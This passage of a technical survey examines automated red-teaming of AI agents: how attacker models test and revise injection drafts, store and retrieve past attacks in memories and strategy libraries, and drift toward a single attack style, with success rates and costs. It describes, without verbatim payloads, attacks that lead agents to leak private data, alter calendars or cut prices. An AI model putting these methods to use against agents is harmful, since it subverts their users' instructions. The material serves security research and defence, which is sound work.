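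### Revised drafts against independent attempts

Testing drafts takes many runs of the target, so the fair comparison is with an attacker that uses the same number of runs on unrelated attempts. Wallace and colleagues made this comparison with an attacker they prompted but did not train, which tried to make a GPT-5 model break its developer's instructions. One version wrote each attack from scratch, while the other tested its attacks in sequence and could read all the earlier results.

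Both versions succeeded more often with more queries, but the sequential one did better with the same number of queries, and its lead grew as that number rose. Reading earlier results therefore helps even without training. But the experiment counted a case as a success if any attack worked, so it didn't test whether the attacker could pick the right draft to submit. It also matched the two versions only on the number of queries, and an attacker that reads every earlier result has to process much more text.

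Training seems to improve how well a model uses drafts. On a different set of tasks, GPT-Red tended to make more queries than an untrained GPT-5.5, and it succeeded more often when both made the same number.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much feedback helps in a related setting, where the attacker has no practice runs. The attacker plants text at several points in one real run of the target and can read the target's visible actions before writing the next text. The researchers froze a trained attacker, allowed it three injections per run, and removed parts of what it could read.

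| What the attacker can read | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All visible actions and its own earlier attempts | 38.8% |
| The same, without the target's latest behavior | 36.8% |
| A history taken from a different task | 36.0% |
| Neither actions nor history | 29.6% |

In a separate test with full feedback, attacks succeeded in 28.6% of cases with one injection per run and 39.3% with three. Removing feedback therefore eliminated nearly all the benefit of using three injections instead of one.

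But the two middle rows suggest that correct, up-to-date information about this particular target accounts for only two or three of the nine points. The rest may come from other useful context, such as the user's request, or the attacker may have performed badly without a history because it always had one during training. Zhang and colleagues also show that more feedback can never hurt the best possible attacker, since it could ignore what it doesn't need, but they note that a trained attacker may not benefit.

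### Do attackers keep improving?

In self-play, the attacker's success rate during training is a poor measure of its skill. In Wallace and colleagues' smaller experiments, the rate fell whenever the target learned to resist the current approach and recovered when the attacker found another. An attacker could improve while its success rate stayed constant because its target was improving too. It could also make no overall progress, forgetting old attacks as it learned new ones.

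To find out, Wallace and colleagues saved copies of both models, called checkpoints, throughout one of these runs and tested attackers from each stage against targets from each stage. Later attackers did better against nearly every version of the target, including those from much earlier or later in training, while early attackers did poorly against all of them. So the attacker was accumulating skill. The evidence comes from a single task about conflicting instructions, with a smaller target than those GPT-Red faced.

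Zhang and colleagues found similar progress on tool-using agents. Against the same untrained target, their attacker succeeded in 39% of cases before any training, 50% after learning to imitate successful attacks, and 66% after self-play. These rates cover only cases in which the target reached the injected text. During self-play, each side sometimes practised against older versions of the other. The final rate was 57% without these older opponents, 63% when only the attacker faced them, and 66% when both sides did. Each figure comes from a single training run.

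Wallace and colleagues also trained attackers against a target that didn't change. These attackers became better at beating that target and worse at beating others, but the paper gives no numbers for this. Training against several targets at once also kept the attacker from settling on one kind of attack.

Self-play provides a curriculum without anyone choosing a sequence of targets, but only while the two sides stay fairly evenly matched. If the target improves too quickly, every attack fails and the attacker has nothing to learn from. *Learning to Attack and Defend* deals with this by training the attacker on progressively harder material before joint training begins. Zhang and colleagues first train their attacker on 3,995 successful attacks by stronger models. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) doesn't use self-play. It trains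 the attacker against a frozen model and then trains the defender. The two sides don't need to be evenly matched, but the attacker isn't trained to find new attacks as the defender improves.

### What drafts change about credit

The browser agent takes the hundreds of steps in an Atlas attack, so the attacker gets no credit or blame for them individually. The attacker decides what to draft, what to test, how to revise and what to submit, and the reward for all of these decisions still depends on the final attack. The test results enter the attacker's context and affect what it writes next, but they don't change its weights.

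The main benefit of testing drafts is that more episodes can end in success. Suppose 1% of the paragraphs an attacker writes fool Mara's agent, and those work every time. An attacker that tests ten paragraphs before choosing one to submit succeeds in 9.6% of episodes. About 55% of groups of eight episodes then contain a success, compared with 8% without testing. But each group uses 80 practice runs, and a group of 80 untested attempts would contain a success just as often. For the same number of target runs, testing makes success more frequent only if revised drafts work more often than fresh ones.

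The value of testing drafts also depends on why attacks fail. If every draft works 1% of the time by chance, one that passed its test still has only a 1% chance of working again. Repeating the test, as GPT-Red did with its five variants, separates reliable attacks from lucky ones but takes more queries.

Drafts can make the credit problem itself harder. When an untested attempt succeeds, GRPO reinforces the text that worked. When the tenth draft succeeds, broadcasting reinforces the reasoning behind the nine failures as well. (Wallace and colleagues don't name their algorithm, but they describe updating the model on each whole attempt and its reward.)

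However, the mistakes do less harm than in Evo-Attacker. A useless change to a phone number uses up one of three chances to damage the result, while a useless draft only wastes a query. Some failed drafts also deserve the credit they receive. In another published example, GPT-Red used a series of queries to narrow down a secret PIN. The final reward credits all of these queries, whereas a reward for each query's immediate success would have discouraged the early ones, since none of them could have succeeded alone.

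A trace can also show where an attack went wrong, which the attacker would otherwise need many episodes to infer from successes and failures. The agent may never have reached the planted text, may have read it and dismissed it, or may have tried to comply but filled in the wrong day. Each case needs a different revision. If the attacker misreads the trace, its next draft may get worse, but it is still rewarded only if the attack it submits works.

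Zhang and colleagues go further and estimate credit within an episode. They use PPO, whose second model (the critic) predicts the final reward $V(s_j)$ from everything the attacker has seen before token $j$. The advantage of that token adds up later changes in the prediction:

$$A_j = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l \delta_{j+l}, \qquad \delta_j = r_j + V(s_{j+1}) - V(s_j)$$

The reward $r_j$ is zero until the attacker's last token, and $\lambda$ is 0.95. Suppose the attacker writes its first paragraph and sees how the agent reacts, and the critic's predicted chance of success rises from 10% to 60%. The last token of that paragraph gets credit for the increase of 0.5, and each earlier token gets 5% less credit than the one after it.

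A token 100 places before the end gets less than 1% of its credit directly from the final outcome, so the credit for early steps depends almost entirely on the critic's predictions. If these are accurate, they solve much of the problem that remains with broadcasting. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare the two methods on the attacker, but they did compare them on targets trained against fixed attacks. Adaptive attacks later succeeded 31% of the time against the target trained with PPO and 40% of the time against the one trained with GRPO. The comparison is uneven because a GRPO step took seven to eight times as long as a PPO step, and the chosen GRPO model had trained for only 50 steps.

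### What outside attackers can't see

OpenAI's attackers learn from information that most outsiders don't have. The Atlas attacker reads the target's private reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to users. The company gave it this advantage deliberately and expects it to help find weaknesses before others do.

GPT-Red often gets the agent's token probabilities as well, which show how close a failed attack came to working. Suppose two biscuit paragraphs both fail, but the first gives the agent a 0.1% chance of starting the calendar call the attacker wants and the second gives it a 5% chance. The two failures look the same in the agent's output, but the probabilities show that the second came closer. AutoInject has to rely on another model's estimate instead.

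The attacker in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) has access closer to an outsider's, since it learns only whether an injection worked. Zhang and colleagues' attacker has access between these two levels. It sees recent messages, tool calls and results, but not the target's private reasoning or system instructions. It also receives a specification of the exact tool call or output it has to cause, which an outsider might have to work out.

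Its results show that feedback can help without access to the target's reasoning. OpenAI's test on an office vending machine run by an AI agent shows the same. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a close simulation of it, in which GPT-Red could observe the agent's tool calls. The attacks it developed there achieved all three of its goals on the live machine, including a price cut to 50 cents. In a case like this, an outsider mainly lacks the simulation. Some techniques also require practice runs that match the real run exactly. For example, narrowing down a PIN by repeated queries helps only if the practice target holds the same PIN.

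Even with a good simulation, testing each draft requires a full run of the target. *PIPETTE* (2026) notes that having other models rewrite attacks based on feedback produces strong tests but costs too much when a defender needs thousands of attacks for training. OpenAI can afford far more practice runs than most attackers can.

Wallace and colleagues don't report how GPT-Red performs without the traces or the probabilities, so people outside OpenAI can't tell how much of its success depends on them. They warn that one of their main tests overstates how well real attackers would succeed because it leaves out the other safeguards around the company's products.

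## How attack memories are built, searched and reused

An attacker that tests drafts learns details of one case, such as which wording made Mara's agent open the calendar and which made it pick the wrong day. These details are lost from its context when the episode ends, and training preserves them only indirectly, as small changes to the weights. An attack memory stores the details themselves, so the attacker can look them up in a similar case.

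AutoDAN-Turbo, a 2024 system for jailbreaking chat models, had an early form of attack memory. It experimented on its own and built a library of strategies, described in words, for later attempts to reuse. Newer systems keep other kinds of records, and several of them attack agents.

### What an entry contains

Evo-Attacker stores whole episodes, but only those in which the team failed its task. Each entry starts with the task, how the agents are organised, and which agent's tools the attacker controls. A trace of the attack follows, with the tool calls, the attacker's instructions for changing the results, and the altered results. The attacker can therefore see both when it intervened in an earlier episode and what it changed. *RedCodeAgent* (2025) describes a similar memory for attacks on agents that write and run code. This memory also keeps only successful attacks, and each entry adds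 the attacker's closing reflection and, to encourage faster attacks, the time each tool call took.

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks that unfold over many steps, stores less about each success. In one type of attack, text planted in several tool returns leads the agent from the user's task to an innocent-looking intermediate step, such as searching the inbox, and then to the attacker's goal. After a success, the software saves the user's task, the attacker's goal and the planted texts in an example bank, but not the agent's reactions.

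*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) attacks chat models and keeps statistics as well as past cases. It has 12 attacks, four that people developed and eight that it wrote itself after searching research papers. For each attack, it records the success rate, the number of uses and the number of queries needed. It also tracks which sequences of attacks work best. A language model uses these figures to plan the next attack, and tries to balance proven attacks against ones it has rarely used.

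The number of uses matters because success rates for combinations are based on little data. Twelve attacks give 132 ordered pairs, and the main test has 240 harmful requests. If each request used one pair, an average pair would get fewer than two trials. A pair that works 40% of the time has a 16% chance of succeeding in both of two trials, which would give it a recorded success rate of 100%.

*Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents PIMiner, a system that turns past attacks into general strategies. It keeps a text file for each strategy, containing the general method as a series of moves, successful examples in full, the models and tasks the strategy suits, and the conditions in which it fails. PIMiner also has two short-term memories. One holds every attempt on the current case, with the target's visible reactions and the attacker's analysis. The other summarises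 finished cases from the same benchmark and target in at most 20,000 characters.

The attack agent in *AgentDoG2* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, keeps lessons from failed attacks. It writes a plan before the target starts work. If the attack fails, the agent compares the expected outcome with the actual one and revises the plan. It gets at most two attempts at each combination of task, strategy and channel, so a lesson can improve only one more attempt at that combination. The researchers also kept 888 plans from validated attacks as a benchmark. Each plan belongs to a particular task, and the attack agent adapts it to what the target does in the new run.

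| System | Main record | How the attacker finds it | What it keeps from failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo-Attacker (Yan and colleagues) | Full successful episodes | Five entries nearest to a written query | Nothing |
| Example bank (Jiang and colleagues) | Planted texts that worked | Same user task or same goal, then random | Nothing |
| AutoRedTeamer (Zhou and colleagues) | Past cases and success rates | Nearest cases, plus the statistics | Lower success rates |
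| PIMiner (Wang and colleagues) | Strategies with examples | A model picks up to three | Narrower scope, failure conditions |
| *AgentDoG2* | Lessons and reusable plans | Each plan belongs to one task | Lessons for revising the plan |

### One search in Evo-Attacker

Suppose Evo-Attacker is being used to spoil the book club's outing, and the planning agent has just looked up the train times. The attacker has learned in training to write memory queries that describe the tool and how the plan uses its result. The memory returns the five entries closest in meaning to the query.

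Searches like this usually rely on embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that similar texts get similar lists. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the query's embedding $q$ and an entry's embedding $m$:

$$\operatorname{sim}(q, m) = \frac{q \cdot m}{\|q\|\,\|m\|}$$

The similarity score is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, and it falls as they diverge. The search ranks all the entries by this score and returns the top five, even if their scores are low.

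In this example, probably none of the five entries involves a train, because Yan and colleagues seeded the memory by running the attacker on 500 tasks from the WebShop benchmark and 50 programming problems from HumanEval. The nearest entries might show how the attacker changed a product's details or the output of a test. In the reflection step, the attacker has to decide whether anything in them applies. The wording of a product page is useless in a timetable, but the entry may still show which kinds of fact later decisions depended on.

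If the attacker goes ahead, it writes a new instruction for this timetable, using the old entries as examples rather than copying their text.

### Matching old attacks to new cases

A search by meaning can find entries that look similar but don't help. Wang and colleagues point out that a jailbreak depends mainly on the harmful request, while a prompt injection has to suit both the user's task and the attacker's goal. Suppose the memory holds two attacks, one in another club's notes that made an agent send an email and one in a recipe blog that made an agent create a calendar entry. The club notes share more words with Mara's case, but the attack in the recipe blog produced the tool call the attacker wants.

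Jiang and colleagues retrieve stored attacks by exact matching instead of embeddings. For each new attack, their software looks for past successes with the same user task or the same attacker goal. If it finds fewer than two, it makes up the difference with random entries from the bank. If the bank is empty, it uses fixed, human-written examples. Exact matching is predictable, but it treats "summarise the notes" and "what's new in the notes?" as unrelated tasks.

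PIMiner uses a language model as a router to choose which strategies to reuse. The router reads the new case, the target's name and a summary of each strategy, then picks the three most promising strategies. It can also pick a blank template, so the attacker starts from scratch. Evo-Attacker's search has no such option, so its attacker has to reject poor matches during reflection.

The router mainly saves tokens. Compared with loading the whole library, it shortened the attacker's input by 43% with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the attacker and by 61% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The average success rate over four targets fell by 1.2 points with Haiku and rose by 7.5 points with Sonnet. The fall with Haiku is no larger than the effect of a single test case, because each target had at most 21 cases and one case changes the average by about 1.2 points. The library had only ten files, and choosing well from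 hundreds would be harder.

### Successes that don't deserve a place

Evo-Attacker's memory starts empty. In an exploration phase, the attacker works without examples, and the software saves every episode in which the team fails its task. This rule has the same weakness as the reward, because teams also fail on their own. If they failed as often as the unattacked team described earlier, about 16 of the 50 programming tasks would have failed even without an attack, and their episodes would have been saved as successes. Such failures average out over many groups in training, but they stay in the memory, where the attacker may repeatedly retrieve the same one as a proven method. Running each task again without the attack would identify many of these false successes.

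Even a real success may not be repeatable. *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) reran jailbreaks that had worked once. Only about 29% worked again against GPT-5.4 and 43% against o4-mini, because the targets' answers vary between samples.

If most candidate attacks are weak, a memory that stores every attack that works once will collect many that were just lucky. Suppose an attacker tries 1,000 texts, of which 950 work 2% of the time and 50 work 60% of the time. After one trial each, the memory holds about 19 weak texts and 30 strong ones, so 39% of its entries are weak. If each text had to work twice in a row, the memory would hold about 18 strong texts and, on average, fewer than one weak text. The second test takes only about 49 more queries, because the attacker repeats only the texts that worked the first time.

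AutoRedTeamer is stricter about which attack methods it stores. It adds a new attack to its library only after the attack succeeds in at least 30% of trial cases, and it tries to repair attacks that fall short.

### Keeping entries up to date

Entries go out of date when the target or its tools change. Suppose an attack has worked 90 times out of 100, and then an update to the target stops it completely. After 20 failures in a row, a plain average still gives it a success rate of 75%. A running average that gives each new result a weight of one tenth would have fallen to 11%. A memory that stores only successes would not reflect the change, because it has no record of the failures.

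The training algorithm of Yan and colleagues reads from the memory but has no step that adds or removes entries, although they describe the memory as evolving and argue that this helps the attacker keep up with new tools and workflows. The algorithm of Jiang and colleagues adds every success and never deletes anything.

PIMiner revises its entries after each round of attacks on one benchmark and target. A model called the digester reads all the successes and failures. If an existing strategy explains a success, the digester adds the example to that strategy's file, and widens the scope given there if the strategy worked on a new kind of task. If no existing strategy explains the success, it creates a new file. When a strategy fails repeatedly, the digester narrows its scope and records the conditions in which it failed, so the library can improve even after a round with no successes. The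 router reads the scopes, so it should become less likely to choose a strategy for a target where that strategy keeps failing. Wang and colleagues freeze the library during their tests, so these corrections happen only while they build it.

The digester must support every change with a concrete example. An example can prove that an attack failed, but the digester has to infer why. A wrong diagnosis could turn the attacker away from a strategy that works.

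In AutoRISE, a system by Gautam and colleagues, a coding agent edits the program that generates the attacks and keeps an edit only if an overall score rises. The agent records its hypothesis and the result for every edit, including those it discards, in notes kept separate from the program. These notes can help it avoid repeating failed ideas.

Gautam and colleagues also tested how much adding strategies to a library can improve attacks. In attacks on GPT-4.1, one version of their agent could add strategies and adjust settings, much as AutoDAN-Turbo does, while another could rewrite the whole attack program. Over the last 13 of 30 rounds, the rewriting version succeeded in 79% of attempts, the library version in 64%, and a third version that could only adjust settings in 46%. Each strategy added to the library produced new kinds of attacks for only one or two rounds before its attacks began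 to resemble earlier ones. The library version also couldn't change the procedure that combined strategies or matched them to particular requests. The test covered only one chat model, so the gap could differ for agents.

### What a memory of successes leaves out

A memory that holds only successes doesn't show how often each method fails. Suppose an attacker has used method A 90 times with 9 successes, and method B 5 times with 3 successes. Method B's success rate is six times as high, but three quarters of the stored entries are for method A. A search will tend to return more entries for A, so the attacker will use A more and add still more entries for it. AutoRedTeamer's records would show the difference in success rates, although five trials are too few for a reliable estimate.

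PIMiner's library is also lopsided, even though it records failures. Two of its seven strategies supply about 80% of the roughly 100 stored examples. Wang and colleagues treat the number of examples as a sign of how effective a strategy is, but that number also depends on how often the attacker tried the strategy. Some strategies are tied to one target. For instance, all eight examples of one strategy come from attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

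Storing only successes is least useful against the strongest targets. The multi-step injections of Jiang and colleagues never worked on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so a bank that held only successes against that model would have stayed empty, and every attempt would have used the fixed examples. Plain GRPO likewise can't learn from a group in which every attempt fails. Records of failures can still guide later attempts by showing, for example, that the agent read the planted text but ignored it.

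It is still unclear how much records of failures help. Wang and colleagues tested PIMiner without its strategy library and without its memory of other cases, but each contains both successes and failures. To measure how much the failures help, they would have to delete only those records.

### How much of Evo-Attacker's success comes from memory

Yan and colleagues removed one part of Evo-Attacker at a time and measured how far each version lowered the target teams' average scores. The last row of the table comes from their main results and shows, for each kind of task, the most damaging of the four existing attacks they used for comparison. None of those four attacks learns from experience.

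| Version | Code | Research | Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Evo-Attacker | 26.5 | 18.6 | 22.3 |
| No reflection | 17.5 | 11.5 | 15.4 |
| No retrieval | 14.9 | 8.4 | 13.9 |
| No training | 12.2 | 7.7 | 11.4 |
| Best existing attack | 17.2 | 8.9 | 13.8 |

Evo-Attacker has an advantage over the best existing attack only when it is trained and can also retrieve from its memory. Without retrieval, the trained attacker does about as well as the best existing attack on research and web tasks, and slightly worse on code. With the memory but no training, it does worse on all three. This suggests that much of what it learns in training is how to use the memory.

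Reflection matters almost as much as retrieval. On code tasks, removing reflection lowers the score by 9 points, and removing retrieval lowers it by 11.6. Yan and colleagues explain that without reflection, the attacker doesn't check whether past attacks fit the present case and uses its three alterations on unimportant results. Retrieving past attacks therefore adds little without this check.

Yan and colleagues don't say whether they retrained the attacker after removing memory retrieval. If they only switched it off for the test, the attacker was missing something it had learned to rely on, and the losses of 8 to 12 points overstate the memory's value. An attacker trained without memory from the start might have found other ways to plan.

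It is also surprising that removing retrieval hurt research attacks more than web attacks, since 500 of the 550 seed tasks came from WebShop and none involved research. Research attacks lost 10.2 points, more than half their effect, while web attacks lost 8.4 points, just over a third of theirs. If retrieval helped mainly by supplying close matches, web attacks should have lost the most. General examples may be enough, or the attacker may simply do badly when the usual examples are missing from its input.

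Replacing the five nearest entries with five random ones would be a simple test of whether Evo-Attacker's searching matters. In Zhang and colleagues' similar test of feedback, a history from a different task was nearly as useful as the right one. If the same is true of Evo-Attacker's memory, most of the searching could be unnecessary. Yan and colleagues found that attacks became more damaging as the number of retrieved entries rose from 0 to 20, but random entries might have the same effect.

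### Memory without training

Yan and colleagues also gave Evo-Attacker's memory and procedure to Gemini 2.5 Flash without training it. Gemini lowered scores by 16.2 points on research tasks and 18.6 on web tasks, while the untrained GPT-4o-mini lowered them by 14.4 and 23.5. Both did far better than the small open model in the "No training" row, so a more capable model can use the memory well without reinforcement learning.

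Yan and colleagues report no run of GPT-4o-mini or Gemini without the memory, so these results don't show how much the memory contributed. Wang and colleagues made that comparison for their strategy library. They used PAIR, a standard method in which a language model revises an attack over several attempts, and tested it on IPIArena, a set of cases covering tool use, coding and computer use. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the attacker and GPT-4o-mini as the target, PAIR alone succeeded in 3 of 21 cases (14%). It succeeded in 11 (52%) when a router added the three most relevant strategies to the attacker's input, with no change to the attacker's weights. The library also helped five other attacker models.

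PIMiner's ablation supports the same conclusion. Its two memories of other cases raised the average success rate on four targets by 19.8 points with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the attacker and by 17.8 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with an attacker that remembered only its attempts on the current case. Removing either memory alone also lowered the success rate. One memory is a strategy library, which helps with new benchmarks and targets. The other is a summary of recent cases, which records what is working against the current target and is useful only after the attacker has finished a few cases.

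Both versions in this comparison could revise each attack up to ten times, so the extra success comes from remembering other cases. It adds to any gain the attacker gets from reading the target's reactions to its drafts.

### Stored strategies compared with trained attackers

A capable model with a good library may be a cheaper alternative to reinforcement learning if it can attack well without training. Wang and colleagues compare PIMiner with two trained attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, using figures from the PISmith paper for both. On InjecAgent, PIMiner and PISmith succeeded in every case against all three targets when given up to ten attempts per case, and RL-Hammer succeeded in nearly every case. The results differ more on AgentDojo, as the table shows, where PIMiner and PISmith again had up to ten attempts.

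| Target | Best fixed template | PISmith | PIMiner | In PIMiner's training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23% | 78% | 73% | No |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 20% | 81% | 63% | No |
| GPT-5-nano | 2% | 38% | 53% | Yes |

PIMiner outperformed PISmith only on GPT-5-nano, one of the four models Wang and colleagues used to build PIMiner's library, while PISmith trained a separate attacker for each target. PIMiner's test had only 30 cases, so chance could move each of its figures by about 17 points in either direction. The gaps between the methods are around that size or smaller, so the results don't show which method is stronger.

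The attackers also differ in ways other than their use of memory. PIMiner's attacker is Claude Opus 4.7, a frontier model, which receives the result of each attempt before writing the next. It still succeeded in only one of 21 IPIArena cases and one of 30 AgentDojo cases against Claude Opus 4.5.

PIMiner needs far fewer queries to the target than PISmith. Wang and colleagues built its library from four targets and two benchmarks, with 20 cases for each pairing and up to ten attempts per case. This required at most 1,600 target runs, compared with 44,800 for PISmith's AgentDojo attacker. They estimate that the 1,600 runs cost about $20.

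Most of PIMiner's cost, however, comes from the attacker model, which cost about $115 at list prices. The router cost about $7 and the digester $5, bringing the total to $147 with the target runs. Wang and colleagues leave these three costs out of their $20 figure because they assume that users already pay for a Claude subscription. The attacker is expensive because it rereads the strategies and its history at every attempt. It processed about 78 million input tokens, or at least 49,000 per attempt, although about 80% of them came from a cache.

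Wang and colleagues estimate that 10,000 queries to GPT-5 cost more than $100. At that rate, the target runs for one PISmith attacker would cost roughly $450 or more, plus the computing power for training. A new target would require a new attacker, whereas the $147 library draws on four targets.

Query counts leave out even more of the work behind AutoRedTeamer. Zhou and colleagues count 60,000 model calls to build AutoDAN-Turbo's library and 82 to add attacks to AutoRedTeamer's. AutoRedTeamer then succeeded more often than AutoDAN-Turbo against Llama-3.1-70B (82% compared with 67%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (28% compared with 2%), but less often against GPT-4o (69% compared with 76%). However, AutoRedTeamer started with four attacks that people had developed and took further ideas from published research. The 82 calls don't include the work of discovering those attacks, whereas AutoDAN-Turbo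 had to find its strategies by experiment.

The comparison with trained attackers also depends on how many attacks a tester needs. While PIMiner was building its library, the attacker model cost about 72 cents per case. Wang and colleagues set the model to reason less during tests, which lowers the cost, but each new case can still take ten calls to a strong model and ten runs of the target. RL-Hammer and PISmith can write an attack for a new case with a single pass through a small model. For a few dozen cases on several targets, a strategy library is likely to be cheaper. A developer who wants 10,000 attacks to train a defence would pay about $7,200 at the 72-cent rate, which is enough to train a separate attacker for each of several targets.

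## Why trained attackers settle on one kind of attack

Trained attackers tend to repeat one kind of attack because a reward based only on success is as high for the hundredth use of a trick as for the first. Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse. Ten thousand attacks are much less useful to a developer if most of them are the same attack in different words, and an attacker that always tries one approach can miss an agent's other weaknesses.

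### How one pattern takes over

Suppose the attacker can get the biscuit entry into Mara's calendar with either a polite request or a blunt order. Both always work and everything else fails, but at first the attacker writes polite requests in 4% of attempts and orders in 1%. In 1,000 attempts, training reinforces the polite request about 40 times and the order about 10 times. If each reinforcement multiplies a pattern's weight by 1.05, the polite request's lead grows from 4:1 to about 17:1, even though both work equally well.

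Attacks phrased as orders then nearly disappear from training. Once 99% of attempts are polite requests, 92% of groups of eight contain only polite requests, and GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt succeeds.

Even a small difference in success rate keeps pushing an attacker toward one kind of attack. If polite requests work 60% of the time and orders work 50%, an attacker that makes polite requests in a share $p$ of its attempts succeeds at a rate of $0.5 + 0.1p$. This rate is highest at $p = 1$, so the best policy never uses orders.

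*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to this objective and argues that a KL term only pushes against it. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so a pattern that appears twice as often gets half as much reward per success. Each pattern's share of attempts then becomes proportional to its original reward, here 55% and 45%. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) describes attackers for chat models that are trained toward the same kind of distribution. In this example, the success rate falls only from 60% to about 55%. But under strict proportionality, a hundred patterns that each work 1% of the time would together get as many attempts as one pattern that always works.

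PISmith's entropy bonus works against collapse, but *PIPETTE* points out that it relaxes exploration as soon as the attacker has found something that works.

### RL-Hammer's diversity rewards

Wen and colleagues found that a single RL-Hammer run often converged on a nearly universal pattern. In one run, the attacker left every goal unchanged and put much the same sentences around it. They note that someone could use those sentences as a fixed template without the trained model. Runs with different random seeds settled on different patterns, one deferential and another commanding. We would expect this from the biscuit example if chance decides which workable pattern gets ahead early.

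They then tried to get more variety from a single attacker by adding a reward for low similarity between its attacks, using one of four measures. BLEU counts shared sequences of words, BERTScore compares words by their meaning in context, and embedding similarity compares whole texts. For the fourth, GPT-4o-mini judged whether two attacks used the same strategy.

| Diversity reward | BLEU | BERTScore | Embedding | Same strategy, per judge | ASR |
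|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 100% |
| BLEU | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 100% |
| BERTScore | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 98% |
| Embedding | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Judge | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 98% |

Each reward improved its own measure and barely reduced attack success. But when Wen and colleagues read the attacks, they found the same strategy with superficial changes. The attacker varied capital letters and wording under the BLEU reward, and put an irrelevant question in front of the same core text under the embedding reward. The problem is also visible in the BLEU row, where word overlap almost vanished but embedding similarity rose.

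The judge was probably counting different goals as different strategies, even though its instructions were specifically about strategy. It also gave a score of 0.00 to the attacker's bare goals, with no attack text around them. These all use the same strategy of stating a request plainly. *CoFiBreak* (2026) reports a similar flaw in embedding distance, which depends partly on the attack's goal.

### A conversation that shrinks to one message

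An attacker that converses with its target can vary its attacks more than one that plants a single text. In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) tested what such an attacker would learn to do. Their attacker, Slingshot, has 7 billion parameters and no tools. It tries to talk a larger, tool-using agent into an action the agent would normally refuse, such as sending out private data. It can't plant text in the agent's data, and it sees only the agent's replies and shortened tool results. The tasks run in AgentDojo's environments, where a program checks whether the agent made the forbidden calls.

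Slingshot could send up to three messages of at most 64 tokens each. Half of its training attempts were against an agent with ordinary instructions and half against one that was also told to be vigilant about security. On 41 difficult tasks kept out of training, it succeeded in 67.0% of attempts, compared with 1.7% for the same model with an adversarial prompt but no training.

Slingshot learned to send short messages that read like system instructions, rather than the complex social engineering Nellessen and Kachman had expected. Separate training runs produced variants of the same style. The researchers also trained a version that could send only one message, of up to 1,024 tokens, but its messages still shrank to about 70 tokens. During training, its success rate on the difficult tasks peaked at 73.1%, compared with 77.4% for the three-message version. When the researchers removed a penalty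 for repetitive text, messages often grew to the full limit, but mostly by repeating the same demand.

A long interaction therefore doesn't always require a long plan. If one message is enough for an attack to succeed, a high success rate in conversations is poor evidence that a training method can assign credit to the turns that mattered. One simple way to check whether one message is enough is to compare the attacker with a single-message version, as Nellessen and Kachman did.

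Their design favoured short attacks in several ways, however. Three messages of 64 tokens leave little room for persuasion. They also kept only tasks on which the untrained attacker had succeeded at least once in 100 attempts, which excludes tasks that only a careful plan could solve. The reward may have discouraged probing as well:

$$R = (R_{\text{success}} + R_{\text{shape}}) \times \text{penalties}$$

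Here $R_{\text{shape}}$ is a judge's score from 0 to 1 for how coherent the strategy is, and a refusal anywhere in the conversation halves the total. An attacker that meets a refusal, changes its approach and succeeds with a coherence score of 0.5 gets 0.75, while a perfectly coherent attack that fails without a refusal gets 1.

Results on chat models differ. In *SEMA* (2026), an attacker trained only on outcomes learned multi-turn plans that differed in meaning between runs. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that multi-turn conversations exposed more weaknesses than single prompts with the same harmful intents, partly because messages that look harmless alone can work in sequence. But *MT-JailBench* (2026) cautions that one multi-turn method may beat another simply because it has a larger search budget. A larger budget could also explain Slingshot's four-point gap, since three messages give the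 attacker three chances to find wording that works.

### Counting distinct attacks

In *PIPETTE*'s experiments, PISmith collected 7,132 successful attacks against a small Qwen model, and RL-Hammer collected 4,282. To find out how many different ideas these contained, the researchers had a language model describe how each attack redirected the agent, leaving out task details such as names and account numbers. They turned the descriptions into embeddings, the columns of a matrix $X$, and looked for a small set of recurring components $D$:

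$$\min_{D,\Gamma}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert X - D\Gamma\rVert_F^2 + \alpha\lVert\Gamma\rVert_1$$

The weights $\Gamma$ determine how much of each component goes into each description. The $\alpha$ term pushes most weights to zero, so only a few components account for each attack. Another model then grades, from 0 to 1, how fully the components explain an attack from another source.

The researchers rebuilt the components after every 25 training steps and tested them on a separate set of attacks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on the Qwen model and 0.35 on a Llama model, while PISmith's stopped rising or fell after the first 50 steps, so most of the later successes added little that helped explain the unseen attacks. Those attacks all came from one method, which imitates the formatting of chat messages, so the test would not detect new strategies unrelated to that method.

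A simpler approach sorts successes into families and looks at how evenly they are spread. If a share $p_k$ of successes belongs to family $k$, the effective number of families is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\right)$$

Suppose 91 of 100 successful biscuit paragraphs are polite requests and the other nine each use a different approach. A plain count gives ten approaches, but the effective number of approaches is 1.65.

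Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, followed three training runs against a chat model and sorted successful attacks into seven families. Requests framed as fiction or hypotheticals grew from 14% of early successes to 63% of late ones, while the first-try success rate rose from 4% or less to between 58% and 81%. The degree of collapse varied between runs. In one run, the entropies reported for the last four updates correspond to about two effective families, although a single update in that run produced as many as 889 successes. Another run ended with four families that each made up between 17% and 32% of successes.

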